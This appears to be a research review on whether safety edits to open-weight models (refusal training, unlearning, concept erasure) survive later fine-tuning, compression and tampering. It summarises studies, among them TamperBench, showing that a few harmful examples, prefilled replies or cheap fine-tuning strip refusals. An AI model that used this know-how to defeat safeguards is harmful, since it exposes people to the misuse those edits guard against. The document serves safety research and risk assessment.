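# Whether Safety Edits to Open Model Weights Survive Later Modification

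## What are post-hoc safety edits, and what can happen to weights after release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A hospital, university or small company can adapt such a model even if it could never have afforded to train one, but the developer gives up control over what people do with it.

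A post-hoc safety edit is a change that a developer makes to a trained model's weights before release to stop the model doing something harmful. Many developers make such edits so that a model declines harmful requests, lacks certain dangerous knowledge or cannot draw certain images. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them again, and the edit may or may not still work afterwards. Open-weight models have considerable abilities, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best of them trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

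### Weights and how training changes them

These models are neural networks, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. The weights determine what text the model produces from the text it is given. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters (the weights plus some other learned numbers) for the larger model, in a 60.8 GiB file that fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Such a file has no labels showing which numbers hold a fact about chemistry and which produce a refusal.

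Developers set the weights in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computation. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. Pretraining the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on a single chip.

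Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes how the company fine-tunes its own models. It first trains the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it too, and the training algorithm uses the same arithmetic to adjust the weights whether the examples teach French contract law or polite refusal.

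Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a great deal of memory, because every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of that cost. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tried, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. The saved file for one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

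B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can keep B and A in a small separate file or add BA to W₀, which gives an ordinary set of weights of the original size. Freezing W₀ keeps the safety edit in those weights but does not protect its effect, because the model computes with W₀ + BA, and BA can cancel the edit.

Image generators also have weights. A text-to-image diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To generate an image, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in repeated steps until a picture remains, as outlined in *FouriScale* (2024), a paper on generating large images. The design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Cross-attention layers let the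 words of the prompt influence each step, so two prompts applied to the same noise give different pictures. People also fine-tune these networks, often with LoRA, to add a particular face, product or drawing style.

### Three families of edit

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing its knowledge. A model trained this way declines to write a text message that pretends to be from the recipient's bank and asks for a card number, although it can still write a good bank notice. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way to refuse requests for a wide range of content, including illicit advice.

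Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Suppose a publisher objects that a model can retell one of its novels chapter by chapter. If unlearning worked perfectly, the model would still answer questions about the book, but its answers about the plot would be guesses. Safety researchers apply the same idea to dangerous material, such as the biology that would help someone make a weapon.

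Concept erasure is unlearning applied to an image generator, so that it no longer depicts a given person, style, object or kind of content. For example, if the developer has erased a living painter's style, a user who asks for a harbour in that style gets a harbour in some other style.

The main alternative to post-hoc editing is pretraining data filtering, which removes material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Developers can combine the two. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and then added refusal training.

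External filters are a different kind of safeguard from safety edits, and a much weaker one for open weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, the finished product that combines one or more models with an interface, web access and checks on inputs and outputs. A filter is one of those checks, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers. It works in ChatGPT because OpenAI runs it. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out, so only a safeguard inside the weights presents any obstacle to a determined user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds some value in shipping filters with a model, since they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into their products.

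### What people do to weights after release

Downstream modification means any change that a third party makes to the weights or internal workings of a released model. The main kinds are these:

- Benign fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on harmless data for an ordinary purpose. Bengio and colleagues give legal drafting, medical note-taking and support for minority languages as typical uses.
- Harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model on purpose to comply with requests it used to refuse, or to get better at something dangerous.
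- Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one in the hope of joining their strengths.
- Compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little.
- Changes to internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model is working. Here the weights file can stay exactly as the developer published it.

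Compression affects every part of a model, even when it is done with no bad intent. OpenAI itself compressed most of the gpt-oss weights to about 4.25 bits each and did its later training with the weights in that form, so refusal training and compression went together. When a third party compresses a model after release, the safety edit has already been made, and nobody may have checked how the rounding affected it.

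Tampering here means any downstream modification that weakens a safeguard, whether or not that was the aim. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the word for secret interference with a system during its development, but the wider sense is more useful for open weights because safeguards can be weakened by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists both benign and deliberately harmful fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

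Careless and malicious modifiers behave quite differently. A careless modifier, such as a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes, does not want to lose the safeguards. It chooses its data and method for its own reasons, trains once or twice, and probably never tests whether the model still refuses what it refused before. A malicious modifier chooses a method because it defeats the safeguard, checks the result, and tries something else if the first attempt fails. An edit might therefore survive the clinic's fine-tuning but not a deliberate attack. Such an edit would still be worth making, since most people who adapt models are more like the clinic, but its survival there would be little evidence about worst-case misuse.

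Attackers also share the models they modify. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Once one person has removed a safety edit and shared the result, others can get past the edit by downloading that version. This makes it less reassuring that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, as Bengio and colleagues cautiously observe.

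### What it means for an edit to survive

An edit survives a modification if the modified model still refuses harmful requests, still lacks the unlearned knowledge or still cannot produce images of the erased concept. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after further training. Resurgence is the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning, even on unrelated images.

A stricter definition compares the released model M with T(M), the model after a modification T. Let H be a score for the behaviour that the edit was meant to prevent, and U a score for ordinary usefulness. The edit survives a budget b if every modification T within that budget that keeps U(T(M)) above a chosen floor also keeps H(T(M)) below a chosen ceiling.

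It is hard to establish that a safety edit survives every later modification, because nobody can try them all. A published claim of survival covers only the modifications that the testers tried. A single successful attack refutes the claim, while failed attacks support it only as far as the attackers were competent and their methods varied. So far the methods have not varied much. Casper and colleagues find that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, with much less attention to merging, compression and changes to activations as ways of attacking hardened models. These are models given extra training to make their safeguards last.

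An attack or a defense should count as successful only if the model remains useful. If a modification stops a model refusing but leaves it producing nonsense, the attacker has gained nothing, yet a test that counts only refusals would record a success. A defender can cheat by destroying most of the model's general ability, which makes it hard to use for any purpose, good or bad. According to Casper and colleagues, techniques that withstand repeated fine-tuning do tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency substantially.

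The amount of effort spent on modification matters most, because no known edit lasts against unlimited effort. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at most make this onerous. Results so far fit that view. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight language models they tested. Tamper resistance is therefore a measure of how much modification a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers assess it in several ways, but none is complete.

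| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Updates to the weights | How many examples go into each update, and how large the update is |
| Tokens | Fragments of text used in the training | How well the text suits the modifier's purpose |
| Money or computing time | The bill for processors | Skill, and the fall in prices after the test |
| Effort | Working time, failed attempts, the search for suitable data | Any standard unit |

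The choice of unit can make one defence look much stronger than another. Casper and colleagues note that people who design defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best existing methods resist several hundred training steps. Some of this difference may come from the units, since a step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would process 9,600 examples.

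A claim that an edit survives modification is informative only if it specifies the kind and amount of modification, the number of attempts and whom the edit is supposed to stop. "Survives 500 steps" gives only the amount, which is close to meaningless on its own. A small firm that lightly adapts a customer-service model may never reach 500 steps, so the edit is durable for that firm. But someone with a modest budget and a free weekend can run 500 steps, look at the result, change the data and repeat this many times. Casper and colleagues point out that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is almost nothing compared with the 2.1 million processor hours used to train gpt-oss. Suitable training data might be harder to get than processor time, at least in specialised fields, though Casper and colleagues consider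 it unclear how much of a bottleneck this is.

### Why a release cannot be reversed

A developer cannot repair a failed edit once the weights are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 to show why. The first was an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and about 24 hours later the faulty one was out of service.

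The second was gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each download is a complete copy on a machine that OpenAI does not control. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault, it could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the system prompt on those machines or taken the old weights back. OpenAI warns in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

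The comparison is about what a developer can do after a mistake, and Casper and colleagues do not suggest that gpt-oss needed a recall. Some measures can slow the spread of a released model, though they cannot end it. A hosting site can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can make a harmful model disappear faster by offering a safer replacement.

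The developer also cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights. A company that serves a closed model can watch for signs of misuse and correct a safeguard when it begins to fail, but an edit to open weights may fail on thousands of machines before the developer hears of it. Because old copies remain in use for as long as anyone wants them, the edit also has to withstand modification methods that nobody had thought of at release.

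## Why might an edit hide an ability without removing it?

A small amount of further training can often undo a safety edit. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning tends to leave abilities intact and add a thin layer of control over them, so a later modifier only has to disturb that layer. Such an edit suppresses an ability without removing it, because the model stops displaying the ability but the weights still contain what the model would need to display it.

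Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning had removed the fact from both models, nobody could work out from the weights which world each came from. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal requires

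I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Unlearning aims at this, at least in name, and refusal training does not.

### The wrapper experiments

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so it is hard to say what an edit has removed. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies small models whose abilities the researchers could specify in advance. In the main experiment, a model of about three million parameters learned several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

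Fine-tuning seems to have hidden the models' ability to count *a* without removing it. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when asked to count *a*, but after the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count *a* again and got worse at counting *b*. In most settings, a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activations, could still predict the number of *a*'s. Jain and colleagues call the small part that fine-tuning added a wrapper.

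The researchers also retrained the models on the original task, counting *a*. Models whose earlier training had covered *b* reasonably well recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 updates, while those whose earlier training had barely covered *b* took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 updates, and learned to count *a* only at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights).

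A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model pretrained without twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one edited model that started with the same share.

| Updates of retraining | Twists trained away | Twists never learned |
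|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The individual figures are noisy, and some of the other edits had left many twists in place to begin with. Still, all six edited models were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 updates.

The experiments used tiny models and mostly gentle fine-tuning. At higher learning rates the original computation sometimes changed, particularly when the model could not use the old skill as a shortcut on the training data. The experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper, and readily does when an existing ability nearly fits the new task, but they cannot show that every safety edit to a large model is a wrapper.

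### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that in larger models, refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with refusal training, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The researchers then took the base version of the model, which had no refusal training, and made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently already learned how a refusal continues during pretraining, so refusal training could get most of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

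Qi and colleagues checked whether it had in fact worked this way. They compared the next-token predictions of the base and refusal-trained models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. A little probability shows why this matters. The chance that a model gives harmful answer h to request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

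Training can make a model very unlikely to give a harmful answer just by making it unlikely to start one. The model then remains about as likely as the base model to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When a reply already contained ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 51.5% of the time.

The likely cause is the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write half of a harmful one and then refuse. When developers score a model on its own replies, those replies nearly always open with a refusal, so training seldom affects what the model would write if it didn't refuse. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the early tokens of replies most, and it raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

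Training can make refusal less shallow. Qi and colleagues gave the Llama model extra training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which cut the 51.5% figure to 2.9%. This model also kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary data, though deliberate harmful fine-tuning still broke them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged order of training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, so shallow refusal does not come from a failure to detect harm.

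Qi's result concerns which part of the reply the edit changes, while Jain's concerns which part of the network it changes. The two results are compatible, but even if an edit affected refusal at every token of the reply, it could still be a wrapper around an intact ability.

### A toy example

As an illustration that does not describe any real network, suppose a model's output is g × c, where c represents an ability and g is a gate that lets it through. The target output is 5, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(gc − 5)². Each training step changes one number by 0.02 times the slope of the loss.

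In the first case, the ability is intact, so c stays at 5, and the edit has set g to 0. The slope with respect to g is 25(g − 1), so each step moves g halfway back to 1. The error halves with each step and falls below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps.

Now suppose the model never learned the ability. The gate stays open at g = 1, and c starts at 0. The slope is c − 5, each step removes 2% of the error, and the error falls below 1% of its starting value after 228 steps.

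The gate recovers faster because the intact ability multiplies every change to it. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, and if the target and the intact ability were both 1, the two cases would take equally long. The example still shows how one training method can restore a hidden ability much faster than it builds a new one.

The gate may also control a second ability with a value of 3. Training on the first ability opens the gate, and the second output returns to 3 even though the training included no examples of that ability. If the second value were 0, the second output would stay at 0 when the gate opened.

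If safety edits work like gates, lost abilities should return quickly after training on a few examples, perhaps even examples on a different subject. A model that never learned the material should take longer to learn it with the same training. This last prediction is the most informative, because fast recovery alone might only mean that the material is easy to learn.

### Do the predictions hold?

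Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They made the classifiers unlearn a set of unusual airplane pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the rest of the training data, and accuracy on the unlearned pictures rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearning methods. A classifier trained from the start without those pictures stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning, so the extra accuracy must have come from something the unlearning had left behind.

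There was no such contrast with typical pictures, presumably because a classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane whether or not it was trained on that photograph. A test of removal therefore needs material that the model could not get right without having been trained on it.

Deeb and Roger applied the same reasoning to language models. They had models unlearn a collection of independent facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help much in guessing the year of another, so improvement on the facts left out of retraining suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never undergone unlearning, with all three unlearning methods tested.

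Recovery was lower for facts taught by fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Their explanation agrees with the wrapper account. Evaluations that teach a model new facts to test unlearning may therefore make it look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

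Training data that is "unrelated" in topic may still resemble the unlearned text in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden reason that models recover unlearned material after training on harmless data.

### Edits that change the model's internals

Some edits do more than block access to an intact ability. RMU, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous topics. Probes trained on those activations do poorly, as if the knowledge had been removed, but retraining the model on some of the facts brought back the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues likewise reversed a method that pushes internal representations away from their original values.

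In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that recognise logical patterns, which a researcher can read directly off the weights. Two of the edits they tried made a network stop recognising a pattern but left its encoding almost unchanged. Training on other patterns then restored the lost one in 46% of runs for one edit and 83% for the other, and the weights moved almost straight back toward their values before the edit. The third method, distillation, trains a student network to copy the original on permitted data only. The student's encoding was essentially unlike the original's, and training on other patterns never restored the missing one. Training only on the missing pattern did teach it to the student, but this took a median of 17 passes through the data, compared with 7 and 10 for the two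 edits.

Some edits fall between hiding an ability and removing it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to stop reporting one feature of its input. When training could change only the output stage, resetting a single number raised detection of the feature from 0.504 to 0.820, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training could also change the earlier stage, the same reset left detection at chance (0.501), though more flexible predictors still found traces of the feature inside the network.

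In large models, deeper changes tend to do wider damage. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) put the language model Yi-6B through 100 unlearning requests in a row. Under one moderate setting, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the material the model was meant to forget, and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the material it was meant to keep. The model seemed to have lost both, but brief retraining on the forgotten material restored both accuracies to roughly their old levels. A harsher setting drove both to zero, and retraining raised them only to about 2%, so for practical purposes it had removed the targeted knowledge along with nearly everything else.

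Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, selective forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on material the model should have kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible, and in this test they did not retrain the model on the forgotten material itself.

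"Hidden" and "removed" are therefore better understood as the ends of a scale. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly grades unlearning in three levels and puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest, behavioural suppression. One way to place an edit on the scale is to divide the training needed to restore an ability by the training needed to teach it to a comparable model that never had it. In the toy example, the ratio is 7 to 228, or about 3%. A ratio near 100% would mean that the edit worked as well as never teaching the material, at least against that kind of training.

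### What evidence would tell them apart

A model's ordinary answers cannot show whether an edit removed an ability or only hid it. According to the theory in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), the last stage of a model can suppress an answer whatever the earlier layers still encode. Probes examine the model's internal layers and can show that the information is still there, but the case of RMU shows that a failed probe is little evidence that it is gone.

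Another way to test for a hidden ability is to intervene inside the model. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers that had undergone one of 12 kinds of unlearning and restored features of the forgotten class partway through the network, using values from the original model. Most of the classifiers began recognising the class again, but there was no recovery after one method, which resets whole layers. Because the restored values come from outside the edited model, recovery shows that its later layers can still use them, not that the model can still produce them. Recovery was also high for a classifier fine-tuned without the class, which Jang and colleagues attributed to general visual features left over from pretraining.

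Relearning speed is more informative if there is a baseline to compare it with. Deeb and Roger point out that you can't tell from the number of retraining steps alone whether the information was hidden or absent, and that some defences slow fine-tuning without removing anything. Their test avoids part of this problem by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. If the model recovers the held-out facts, the information was hidden. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or the edit may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on the others does not reach it. The test also needs facts that cannot be inferred from one another, so it does not suit a general skill such as programming.

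The best way to check whether an edit removed an ability is to compare the edited model with one that never saw the material. For a large language model, that means pretraining twice, so researchers have looked for signs that take less compute to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that random damage also moves weights a long way, and that it matters whether the edit changed the weights that the unwanted knowledge depends on.

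## Does refusal training survive fine-tuning?

Refusal training seldom survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens it less, by an amount that depends on the data and on how carefully the user trains the model.

### How developers train refusal

Developers usually train models to refuse during the two fine-tuning stages that OpenAI described. In the first, some of the example conversations show the model politely refusing a harmful request. The second is often preference training, which favours the better of several answers to the same prompt. This can teach the model to decline a request for help with fraud, and it can also correct a model that refuses too readily by favouring helpful answers to questions such as how banks detect fraud.

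The training method affects how a model computes a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters: training on plain examples, training on examples that include the reasoning behind each safety decision, and a preference method. All three models computed refusals differently when trained on reasoning than when trained with the other two methods. But no method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small edits.

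### The 2023 experiments

Early work on refusal mostly concerned users who could only type prompts. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied what happens when users can also fine-tune the model. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

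| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Harmless general instructions, first collection | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Harmless general instructions, second collection | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service, where training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents. Training Llama on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe.

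The results for harmless data were more surprising, because nothing in that data encouraged the models to misbehave. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its refusal training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against refusal. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals of other requests.

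Mixing refusal examples into the harmless data only partly helped. With 500 examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on the first collection fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Does harmless fine-tuning have to weaken refusal?

Researchers have since seen similar losses in newer models and with narrower data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusal in a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. After fine-tuning, those models could still detect that a request was harmful but no longer refused it, which fits the wrapper account.

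Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety comes from poor training choices. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and a smaller Llama model on harmless instructions. By making the updates smaller and steadier, they cut the rate of unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. The rate also depended on the data. Two collections of general instructions raised it to between 16% and 19% under ordinary training, while a third, cut to the same sizes, left it below 0.2%.

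Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training. If θₜ stands for the weights after step t, the average is

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

where η is a number between 0 and 1. A high η holds the average close to the original model, so a sudden lurch in the weights has little effect on it. The averaged model gave unsafe replies about 3% of the time. These figures come from keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains a stock phrase of refusal. A model that apologised and then complied would pass.

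Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should measure safety once a model does its new job well, because a well-meaning user normally trains until then. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first pass or two and then recovered. By the last pass, when the models were usually best at their new task, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. The 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only the 1-billion-parameter model was less safe on average.

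In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be measurement errors caused by incoherent replies. This is unlikely to explain the 2023 results, since Qi and colleagues trained on ordinary written answers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw little risk of incoherence with data of that kind.

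When a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own notes, refusal may survive almost intact or weaken badly, and the clinic can't tell which without testing. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusal much better than standard LoRA during mathematics training and kept competitive mathematics scores. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library that lets downstream developers measure and repair lost refusal, although nobody yet knows whether the repairs last through further fine-tuning. Both approaches depend on whoever modifies the model wanting the safeguard to work.

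### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the basis of a University of Waterloo report, is the broadest current test of deliberate tampering. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack.

The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and one by updating all the weights. Six fine-tuned it on harmful examples, including one in French and three that borrowed ideas from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. The last left the weights alone and disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran.

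To allow for attackers who keep trying, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials for almost every pairing of a model with a kind of tampering. (They made an exception for the attack on internal representations, which took too much computation to repeat.) In the notation used earlier for survival, let M be the original model and Tᵢ(M) the model after trial i. The search discards every trial that fails

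U(Tᵢ(M)) ≥ 0.9 × U(M)

and reports the highest H among those that remain. U is the score on MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a tampered model may lose at most a tenth of its original score. H is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. To produce it, a language model judges whether a reply refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing the harmful content is. A score of 0.74 does not mean that the model complied with 74% of requests.

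All 21 models, including the hardened ones, had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters without added hardening, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. One of the jailbreak-inspired methods was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning came close, at 0.82 when all weights were updated and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker would gain little from the jailbreak-inspired method.

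Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 over the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 over the malicious kinds. The 0.35 probably overstates the risk to a typical user, because the search selected the most harmful result of 40 trials, whereas the clinic would choose the version that handled its notes best.

### Why the test limits lost usefulness

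Qwen3-8B shows why the limit is needed. The original model answered 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. When Hossain and colleagues let the search maximise harmfulness without limiting the loss of capability, full fine-tuning on harmful examples produced a version that answered 18% correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. That version would have looked like a serious failure of refusal training, even though it would have been of little use to a criminal. The limit would have required a score of at least 53%.

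StrongREJECT marks down vague or incoherent replies, but its judge rates how convincing a reply is and may miss errors in one that is detailed and fluent, so a separate check on competence is needed. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable check on general competence. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, its scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests usually fell by at least a tenth too. But changes in MMLU-Pro were unrelated to changes on a test of biology research skills, so limiting the drop in MMLU-Pro gives little assurance that a tampered model is still good at laboratory work.

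The limit also shows that small models seem resistant because their answers are worse. Under malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although they refused about equally often.

### Opposite patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen3

Most of these models come in two versions. The base version has only been pretrained, while the post-trained version has also learned to hold a conversation and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. If refusal training left a lasting trace, the post-trained version should refuse more often after both are tampered with in the same way. The table gives averages over the malicious kinds of tampering. Specificity, a component of StrongREJECT, is higher when the harmful content is more detailed.

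| Model | Refusals, post-trained | Refusals, base | Specificity, post-trained | Specificity, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 9% | 4.60 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 10% | 4.73 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 12% | 20% | 4.71 | 4.33 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 10% | 10% | 4.82 | 4.78 |

In the Qwen3 family, post-training seems to have helped a little. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for the base model. The worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89, so an attacker might need more attempts with the post-trained model but could make it almost as harmful.

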